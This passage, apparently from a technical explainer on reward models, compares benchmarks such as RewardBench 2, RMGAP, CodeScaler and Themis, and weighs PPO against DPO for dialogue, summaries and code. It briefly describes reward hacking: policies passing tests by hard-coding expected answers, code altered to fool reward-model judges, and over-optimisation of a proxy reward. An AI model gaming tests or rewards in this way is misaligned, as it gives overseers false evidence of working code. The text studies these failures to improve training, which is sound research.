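*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. The sixth, Ties, has questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct answer to another, such as red to green. The table compares the paper's top scalar model with a generative judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

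| Domain | Source of the labels | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (scalar) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models that had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | Programs that check a constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | Rubrics and human annotation | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | Rejected responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
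| Ties | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The generative judge scored much higher than the other model in mathematics but lower in most other domains. Both did worst on precise instructions, even though a program can check these constraints exactly. The scores of 98.4 for focus and 66.3 for precise instructions are not directly comparable as measures of difficulty, because the labels and wrong answers came from different procedures. Both models date from 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page lists results for 188 test subjects on the benchmark and does not class it as saturated.

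RewardBench 2 has no code domain, but its scores predict performance on code to some extent. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each prompt from other benchmarks, including a version of HumanEval with more tests. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of their picks, and their mathematics scores predicted the coding results especially well.

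The scores were much less useful for predicting the outcome of training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 across nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but suitable ones with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as a DPO model that scored 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they had a different starting model from the policy. In one case, the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, although both descend from the same base model. The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top models' scores on the first RewardBench and their results in RLHF. A benchmark can help rule out bad reward models, but a developer still has to try the better ones with the actual policy.

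### When the best answer depends on who asks

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the response that is better for any user. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether it can pick the response that suits a particular user. They took prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a new prompt that made that response the best of the four.

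For example, one safety item is about the meaning of "armed robbery". A request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal response, while a request for help with a community workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether rewording it changes the ranking. The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts.

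Zhou and Li tested 24 reward model configurations. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average accuracy on pairs:

| Task | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two (chance: 50) | 73.1 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| Pick the best of four (chance: 25) | 56.1 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 53.4 | 49.2 |

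The low reasoning scores do not show that the model is bad at spotting mistakes, because Zhou and Li kept only correct solutions to the mathematics and coding problems. The four responses to each problem therefore differ only in style. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and explanations of code leave less room for style, which makes the differences harder to detect. The safety items use harmless prompts that sound alarming, and Zhou and Li removed refusals, so a high score does not show whether a reward model can recognise a dangerous answer.

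Generative judges could match the scalar model's accuracy, but their rankings changed much more often when a prompt was reworded. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that ranked all four responses at once, scored 69.8 percent on pairs and 49.3 percent on sets of four. But it gave the same full ranking for all three wordings of a prompt only 16 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the scalar model. If such a judge supplied the reward during training, a policy's reward could change because a user had phrased the same request differently.

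The benchmark can also test DPO as a reward model. A DPO policy implies a reward for any response, equal to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. On pairs, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1 scored 55.4 percent, while a scalar reward model with the same backbone scored 62.7 percent.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so real users' preferences may be less neatly separated than those in this data. Zhou and Li did not train policies with any of these reward models, so they leave open whether a reward model that scores better on their benchmark would produce a better assistant.

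### What passing the tests leaves out

An execution reward avoids both noisy labels and sensitivity to wording, but it covers only what the tests check. Consider this function:

```python
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

KodCode, a large synthetic dataset of programming problems, requires its tests to run every branch of the solution, but this doesn't guarantee that they cover every important input. For example, a test that expects `mean([2, 4])` to return 3 runs every line of the function and passes, even though the function crashes on an empty list. KodCode also risks the shared misunderstandings described earlier, since the same language model writes both the solutions and the tests.

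Paul and colleagues add that test inputs usually meet the conditions stated in the problem. If a function should accept only positive numbers, the tests may never include a negative one, so a program that fails to reject it can still pass. Attackers, however, can send any input. A database query that inserts a user's name unchecked will work for every ordinary name in a test suite but still let an attacker insert commands.

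Code that depends on other files is hard to test. In languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, the compiler works on whole modules, so a fragment often can't run alone. Language models can write tests for entire projects, but Paul and colleagues describe this as difficult and say it has had limited success so far.

Speed and memory use can be measured in principle, but timings vary with whatever else the computer is doing unless the program runs in a tightly controlled environment. Automatic checkers can search for insecure code, but they mostly match known patterns and miss flaws that depend on other files or on what happens while the program runs. Tests don't measure readability, so a clear program and an incomprehensible one get the same reward if both pass.

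These gaps matter more in training than in a one-off check, because PPO also reinforces programs that pass by luck or by hard-coding the expected answers.

### CodeScaler: replacing tests during training

Good tests are also scarce. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a scalar reward model to predict whether a program would pass its tests, so that training a policy would no longer require running its programs.

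They first trained a policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, in the usual way with an execution reward, on 24,000 problems with carefully checked tests from a dataset called DeepCoder. The optimiser was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO without a value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this case, and computes the advantage of each from the group's rewards:

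$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}$$

Zhu and colleagues kept the programs from the last 150 of this run's 250 steps. For each problem, they paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs. Because the policy kept changing as it trained, its programs varied widely in quality. The team also added pairs in which the rejected program was a solution to a different problem, so that the reward model would learn to check whether the code answered the question. Finally, they took Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the scalar model that did best on pairs in RMGAP, and trained it on both sets of pairs.

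A reward model may give a high score to invalid Python because it looks plausible, whereas a test runner would reject it automatically. The system therefore gives a reward of 0 to any response that doesn't contain exactly one block of syntactically valid code. Valid code with a raw score of $z$ gets a reward of $\ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive. A raw score of −2, for example, becomes 0.13, so even a terrible valid program gets a higher reward than an invalid one.

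Zhu and colleagues then trained new policies on the DeepCoder problems with different rewards. The scores below are the average percentage of correct programs across four benchmarks, including CodeContests and MBPP. AceCodeRM-7B is an earlier reward model for code.

| Reward used in training | 8-billion-parameter policy | 14-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
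| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Running the tests | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler is trained to imitate the tests but works better than they do, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its finer-grained scores. If all eight programs for a problem fail, the execution reward is 0 for each of them, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. A reward model still ranks the eight, which helps if the higher-ranked failures are closer to a solution. The checks on CodeScaler do not establish this, because they compare correct programs with incorrect ones. It put the correct program first in 87.9 percent of such pairs, and its top-scored program in a group was correct about 80 percent of the time. Those programs also came from the same base policy and problem set as its training pairs, which probably raised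 both figures.

With the smaller policy, CodeScaler scored 3 points higher than the test-based reward on competition problems from Codeforces and slightly lower on MBPP (75.9 against 76.0). Adding the syntax check and the adjusted reward to the original Skywork model raised its average from 29.3 to 32.0, and the new training pairs account for the rest of the gain to CodeScaler's 38.6.

CodeScaler also allowed training on problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write 20,000 more problems and trained the smaller policy on all 44,000. The policy's average score rose from 38.6 to 39.6, a small gain given that the number of problems had nearly doubled. Under the same conditions, training with the original Skywork model collapsed. Responses became extremely long and the reward fell sharply.

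CodeScaler still depends on tests, but at an earlier stage, because it learned from pairs that tests had labelled. The quality of those tests mattered. When Zhu and colleagues built a version from KodCode's machine-written tests instead, policies trained with it did worse on all three reported benchmarks, scoring 28.2 rather than 30.8 on CodeContests, for example. Counting programs as correct if they passed more than 70 percent of the tests also lowered the average slightly, to 37.9, mainly because of worse results on MBPP. Results on the competition problems improved.

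A reward model is also faster to run. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to choose the best of eight programs, compared with 3.20 seconds for a method that wrote tests and then ran them. Most of the difference came from writing the tests. Running them alone took about 3.5 times as long as scoring with CodeScaler, so a developer who already has good tests saves much less time.

### Themis: judging more than correctness

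CodeScaler learned only from whether programs passed their tests, so it misses most of what tests don't measure. To measure other qualities as well, Paul and colleagues assembled about 8,900 pairs of programs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair compares two programs on one quality: correctness, speed, memory use, readability (including ease of maintenance) or security. Some pairs come from the GitHub commits described earlier and others from existing collections, such as slow and fast solutions to the same contest problem.

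They tested 45 existing reward models along with their own, Themis-RM, which they trained in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy in percent for a selection, with chance at 50:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
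| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (generative) | 39.1 | 20.2 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 79.3 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 91.8 |

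Paul and colleagues conclude that current reward models are largely unusable for qualities other than correctness. That is fair for speed, where no existing model scored above 67.1 percent, but too harsh for the best models on security and readability. Much of the weakness is also hard to see in the last column, because more than half of the pairs are about correctness and only 289 are about memory.

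LMUnit's scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, although it came second on RewardBench 2 with 82.1. This is probably because it often gave both programs the same grade, and ties count as errors. Paul and colleagues blame the low resolution of scores written as text, and found that the problem was even worse for generative models that create their own rubrics.

Themis-RM was trained first on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on the 350,000 code pairs. The prompt named a single quality to judge in 65 percent of the code examples, listed all five in another 20 percent, and named none in the rest. Training on the general pairs first helped, as did two additions to the usual loss. One addition trains the model to keep predicting the text of the chosen response, and the other discourages extreme scores.

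Training a reward model on several code qualities together improved its scores on each of them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1 percent on readability, while the full Themis-RM-8B scored 86.1. In the same comparison, scores rose from 83.7 to 92.0 for memory, from 87.3 to 93.3 for security, and by about a point for correctness and speed. Some of the improvement may come from more data, since the single-quality models were trained on fewer pairs in total. A model trained only on correctness still scored 75.6 percent on security, perhaps because changes that improve one quality often fix a bug as well.

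Naming the quality in the prompt made less difference. Without such prompts in training, the overall score fell from 89.8 percent to 87.9. Training five separate models and merging their weights did much worse, at 77.1 percent. Paul and colleagues suspect that the models' scores were on different scales. This can happen because the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the differences between scores.

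Training on several languages also helped. With 50,000 training pairs in each case, a model trained on all eight languages averaged 85.3 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for a model trained only on Java and 78.6 percent for one trained only on Python.

Themis-RM has an advantage on this benchmark because about nine in ten of the readability pairs come from the same commit-mining procedure as its training data, although from different projects and later dates. Two further tests reduce this advantage. In the first, reward models ranked 40 programs for each of a set of contest problems, and Paul and colleagues measured how well the top ten captured the fully correct ones. Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B both scored about 95 percent. Athene-RM-70B, the best existing model in the table, scored only 25 to 29 percent, so its good score on pairs did not carry over to finding the best program in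 a long list.

The second test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks that can fool a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got about 57 percent right, and CodeScaler-8B, which was trained from it, got 72 to 75 percent. Learning from test results had barely changed the model's correctness score on the main benchmark but made it much harder to fool. Themis-RM-8B did about as well as CodeScaler-8B, and Themis-RM-32B reached 81 to 83 percent. Even the largest model preferred the wrong program in nearly one case in five, and a policy has many chances to find such cases during training.

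## Choosing between PPO and DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 and found that it matched or beat PPO in their experiments. A year later, Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more carefully and found that it beat DPO, by a modest margin for dialogue and a very large one for code. But the two algorithms usually train on different data, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the algorithm.

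The terms for these differences follow *BPO* (2024). In *offline* training, all responses come from a dataset fixed before training. In *online* training, some come from intermediate versions of the policy. Training is *on-policy* only if every response comes from the current policy. Ordinary DPO is offline and iterative DPO is online. PPO is close to on-policy because it makes only a few updates on each batch before sampling a new one.

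### Dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF. For ordinary DPO, they used the dataset's own pairs. For iterative DPO, the policy generated new responses and a reward model labelled them. The table shows each policy's average score from a different reward model, not used in training, and GPT-4's verdicts comparing the policy's replies with the dataset's chosen replies.

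| Method | Reward score | Wins / ties / losses against chosen replies |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 / 21 / 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 / 18 / 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 / 21 / 22 |

Iterative DPO uses the same loss as DPO, yet it closed more than 60 percent of the gap to PPO in reward score. Much of DPO's disadvantage therefore seems to come from training only on a fixed set of preference pairs.

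GPT-4 also compared the policies directly on 100 questions. It rated PPO's answer better than DPO's 42 times and worse 30 times, with 28 ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 comparisons and lost 28. These margins are weak evidence that PPO is better, because a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would turn up about one time in five if PPO and DPO were equally good.

The differences were larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues started from a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After DPO, only 55.4 percent of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on SafeRLHF's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8 percent. Four rounds of iterative DPO from the same fine-tuned model raised it to 99.9 percent, about the same as PPO's 99.6 percent. But the iterative DPO policy scored −2.96 for helpfulness,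 while PPO scored +4.47, on a scale where a model released by the dataset's creators scores 0.

Both methods did worse with less data. With only one of the helpfulness subsets of HH-RLHF, DPO's reward score fell to 0.544, losing most of its lead over the SFT model, which scored 0.532. PPO's score fell by more, but at 0.602 it was still well above the SFT model's.

### Code

For APPS, Xu and colleagues gave PPO a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For iterative DPO, they sampled five programs per problem and used the tests to label them. If none of the five passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen program. They trained three sizes of Code Llama, Meta's 2023 family of code models. The table gives pass@5 in percent at the three difficulty levels.

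| Model size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 13 billion | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| 34 billion | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

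Iterative DPO made every model worse at every level. PPO did not improve the smallest model, helped the middle one somewhat and more than doubled the largest one's score on competition problems. It is unclear why the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did not improve. It may have passed the tests too rarely to learn from them, but before PPO it solved nearly as many problems as the 13-billion-parameter model, which did improve. Small size does not always prevent improvement, since Zhu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter policy in *CodeScaler* gained 12 points from an execution reward.

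On CodeContests, Xu and colleagues used only the largest model and allowed it ten submissions from a thousand programs per problem:

| Method | Validation problems solved (%) | Test problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3 | 15.2 |
| DPO | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 19.7 | 22.4 |

PPO raised the number of test problems solved by 12 out of 165, enough to beat the 16.4 percent scored by AlphaCode's 41-billion-parameter model. The DPO pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, so the policy had written none of them. After one pass through these pairs, the policy produced meaningless snippets of code.

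The comparison favours PPO in some respects. Xu and colleagues ran PPO for 16 passes over the problems, with fresh programs each time, and kept the version that did best on validation problems. They stopped DPO after one pass because its performance was deteriorating. They tried several batch sizes for DPO and three values of $\beta$, which made little difference on APPS, but they report only one learning rate. PPO also needed tuning, since with a small batch it could perform worse than SFT on APPS.

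The choice of reference model affected DPO far more than PPO. With the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama before fine-tuning as the reference, DPO averaged 0.24 percent on APPS and PPO averaged 13.8 percent. With the SFT model as the reference, DPO averaged 12.8 percent and PPO 15.1 percent. Even then, DPO hardly improved on the SFT model, whose own scores average about 12.7 percent when weighted by the number of test problems at each difficulty level.

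### The three-action example

Xu and colleagues also argue that the DPO loss permits bad policies that the RLHF objective rules out. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. The dataset contains a single pair, with $y_1$ chosen over $y_2$. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the equal reference probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

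$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however small $a$ may be. The policy in the second row therefore has a perfect loss:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO should find | 1 | 0 | 0 |

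The policy gives 90 percent of its probability to a response that does not appear in any comparison. The RLHF objective excludes this policy because the best policy under that objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability for any finite reward.

The example completes the proof of a theorem. The first part, which follows from the derivation of DPO, is that if a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective for it also minimises the DPO loss. The example proves the second part, that some policies minimise the DPO loss but don't maximise the RLHF objective for any such reward model.

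The theorem does not prove that DPO training would reach one of those extra solutions. If a policy has one adjustable score per response, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, a DPO update on the pair raises the score of $y_1$, lowers the score of $y_2$ by the same amount and leaves the score of $y_3$ unchanged. If the probabilities start at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, moving the two scores by 2 each gives 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06, so $y_3$, the response outside the data, becomes less probable.

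The outcome changes if the rejected response starts much more probable than the chosen one. Suppose the chosen response, the rejected response and $y_3$ have probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2. Raising the chosen response's score by 1 and lowering the rejected response's score by 1 changes these to 0.22, 0.45 and 0.33. The rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one gains, and $y_3$ gains the difference, although it would lose it again if training continued long enough. Code pairs can easily start this way, because a program that the policy has just written and that failed its tests may be fairly probable under the policy, while a correct solution written by someone else is very improbable.

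A neural network also shares its parameters across responses, so an update for one pair can change the probability of any other response. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from making them more probable. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO made the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, as intended, but it also raised the probability of other responses that the SFT model already favoured.

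PPO and DPO differ less in practice than in the example, because a language model rarely gives a response a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 1 percent and splits the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. If the reward model mistakenly scores $y_3$ one point above $y_1$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, maximising the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and $y_3$ ends up with nearly all the probability. PPO can therefore also favour a bad response that nobody compared, but it has to sample that response during training, which gives developers a chance to notice it and collect a label.

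### Summaries

Xu and colleagues did not test summarisation, but Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the TL;DR comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time and PPO's 57 percent. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the untrained GPT-J, while DPO's fell less.

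People also compared the two policies directly, and preferred DPO's summary in 58 percent of 272 judgements. This is unlikely to be luck, though two people judging the same pair agreed only 65 percent of the time. Rafailov and colleagues then gave both policies news articles instead of Reddit posts. DPO beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time and PPO 26 percent, so DPO's advantage was not limited to the type of text it had trained on.

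DPO had favourable data in this experiment. The TL;DR summaries came partly from models much like GPT-J's SFT version, so the pairs were close to what the policy would write. The PPO policy may also have been weaker than it could have been, since Xu and colleagues recommended their settings later. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia-2.8B model, and used the best of 128 sampled replies as a stand-in for PPO.

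*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on fixed pairs with training on fresh samples, using the same loss for both. The loss was IPO (identity preference optimisation), a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target rather than making it ever wider. The data included the TL;DR comparisons, both parts of HH-RLHF and a set of chatbot comparisons. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model replaced human judges, relabelling all the pairs and later judging the results. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a smaller reward model learned from the same pairs and then labelled new samples.

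The online policies did better on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. This is surprising, because both methods ultimately learned from the same labels. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **More varied responses.** They saved everything that the online policy had generated and trained an offline policy on it in random order. Except on the chatbot comparisons, this hardly helped, so the order mattered as well as the content.
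- **Better responses.** They built pairs from the outputs of the finished online policy, which were very good. An offline policy trained on these improved only slightly on SFT.
- **Larger policies.** The gap remained when they increased the size of the policy.

Building the fixed pairs from responses close to the starting policy's own did help. A developer who can afford only one round of labelling should therefore label the SFT model's outputs rather than a stronger model's. The policies had only 770 million parameters, and no people judged the summaries. Tang and colleagues did not run PPO, so their results are evidence for using fresh samples rather than for PPO itself.

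### When DPO helps with code

*Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* reports that DPO improved results on MBPP and HumanEval, which seems to contradict Xu and colleagues' results on APPS and CodeContests. One difference is that its preference pairs came from the model's own programs, while Xu and colleagues used other people's programs for all the ordinary DPO pairs on CodeContests and some of the pairs on APPS.

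*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer much as tests check code. They paired a correct answer from the model with an incorrect one and skipped problems where its answers were all correct or all incorrect. In a separate run on real users' chat prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst responses to pair. The team varied how often the model generating the responses was updated to the latest weights: never (offline DPO), every few steps, or at every step (online DPO).

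| Method | AlpacaEval (chat, win rate) | Arena-Hard (chat, score) | Math500 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Even offline DPO raised the mathematics score by 6 points, whereas it left Code Llama unable to solve CodeContests problems. With fresh samples, DPO was about as good as GRPO on mathematics, and each did better on one of the two chat benchmarks. The choice between offline and online data therefore mattered more than the choice between these two losses. Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model, did not train on code and did not run PPO. They also report that DPO training often diverged suddenly until they adjusted the optimiser.

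Easier problems, such as those in MBPP, help because the model's own programs for them more often include both passes and failures. On the competition problems in APPS, the largest Code Llama found a correct program in five attempts only 3.9 percent of the time. If the training problems at that level were equally hard for it, about 96 percent of the chosen programs for them came from the dataset. As described earlier, the policy may then learn the style of those programs.

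The loss matters too, since the DPO loss can improve while the correct program becomes less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that driving the rejected response's probability towards zero keeps improving the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response. If both probabilities fall, other responses must become more probable because the total is always 1, and for code most of those responses are probably wrong.

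DPO-Positive, a variant from 2024, adds a penalty for this. Write $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_c - \Delta_r - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_c)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The extra term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. Below that point it grows, and $\lambda$ sets how fast. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO gave log-ratios of +2 and −3 the same loss as −1 and −6. With $\lambda = 5$, the first pair still has a loss of 0.47, but the second has a loss of 0.69, the same as before training. The policy can no longer do well by making the chosen program less probable and the rejected one even less probable.

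This protection is most useful with fixed pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues tried a related remedy, an extra term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. It brought no benefit in their mathematics runs with fresh samples, where the probability of the chosen answers hardly fell. This probability can also fall while a policy improves, as Tang and colleagues found for the dataset's chosen responses under online policies. A policy that learns to write better summaries than the chosen ones will produce the chosen ones less often.

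### DPO's built-in reward

A DPO policy's implicit reward usually ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model does, as in the RMGAP results. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why this gap arises even though both can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same kind of loss.

Razin and colleagues found that a DPO-style model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This counts against the plausible guess that DPO is harder because the model must learn to do both. Their test used routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The DPO-style model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0 percent, yet it never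 produced a valid route itself.

They also prove that a DPO policy can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is about 150. If the policy initially wrote a correct program once in a million attempts, it could learn to rank programs perfectly and still succeed only about once in 7,000. A low DPO loss on code is therefore no evidence that the policy can solve the problems.

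Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to how each reward depends on wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to reflect meaning. Paraphrases usually have similar representations, so training on one also changes the score of the other. DPO's reward is instead a sum over the specific tokens in the response. Making one word more probable at some point takes probability from the alternatives, including synonyms, so raising the reward of one response can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

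In a simple test, a separate reward model and DPO's reward both learned to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing, and both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, while DPO's reward was right only 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. The results on real data were less extreme. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

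| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | DPO's built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
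| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

DPO's reward did worse when the wording changed but better when a model trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this advantage. The third row combines two mathematics datasets with one for code, so it doesn't show that DPO's reward is better for code in particular.

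For chat and summaries, where many wordings can express the same thing, these results favour training a separate reward model and using it to label new samples. Iterative DPO can use such a model as PPO does, which may partly explain why it improved on ordinary DPO for HH-RLHF. For code, tests can label new programs directly, so it matters less how well either kind of reward generalises.

However, a policy that ranks responses more accurately does not necessarily generate better ones. Tang and colleagues trained offline policies that ranked 60 to 70 percent of the dataset's pairs correctly. Their online policies stayed around or below 50 percent, no better than guessing, but generated better responses.

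### The choice by task and data

This table's recommendations for code are the least certain because they rest largely on results from 2023 Code Llama models and on experiments with mathematics.

| Task | What the developer has | First method to try | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Fixed pairs and little compute | SFT on the chosen replies, then DPO | DPO beat SFT on HH-RLHF but fell short of PPO (Xu and colleagues) |
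| Dialogue | A good reward model and compute for sampling | Online DPO, GRPO or PPO | Online DPO and GRPO both clearly beat offline DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) |
| Summaries | Fixed pairs from a model similar to the policy | DPO | DPO beat PPO on TL;DR (Rafailov and colleagues) |
| Summaries | Pairs, a reward model and compute for sampling | Online training with a DPO-type loss | Fresh samples beat fixed pairs at the same KL divergence (Tang and colleagues) |
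| Code | Only other people's correct and incorrect programs | SFT on the correct programs, without DPO on the pairs | DPO solved no CodeContests problems (Xu and colleagues) |
| Code | Passing and failing programs from the model itself, but no compute for more rounds | DPO, with a check that the passing programs do not become less probable | Offline DPO helped in mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) |
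| Code | Good tests, and problems that the model sometimes solves | PPO or GRPO with an execution reward, compared with the SFT model | PPO helped the 13- and 34-billion-parameter models but not the 7-billion one (Xu and colleagues) |

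## Limiting how far training pushes the reward

PPO, GRPO and iterative DPO can keep raising the measured reward for as long as training continues. When the reward only estimates quality, the outputs may stop improving or even get worse as the reward rises. This is called *over-optimisation*, and the usual protection against it is the KL penalty.

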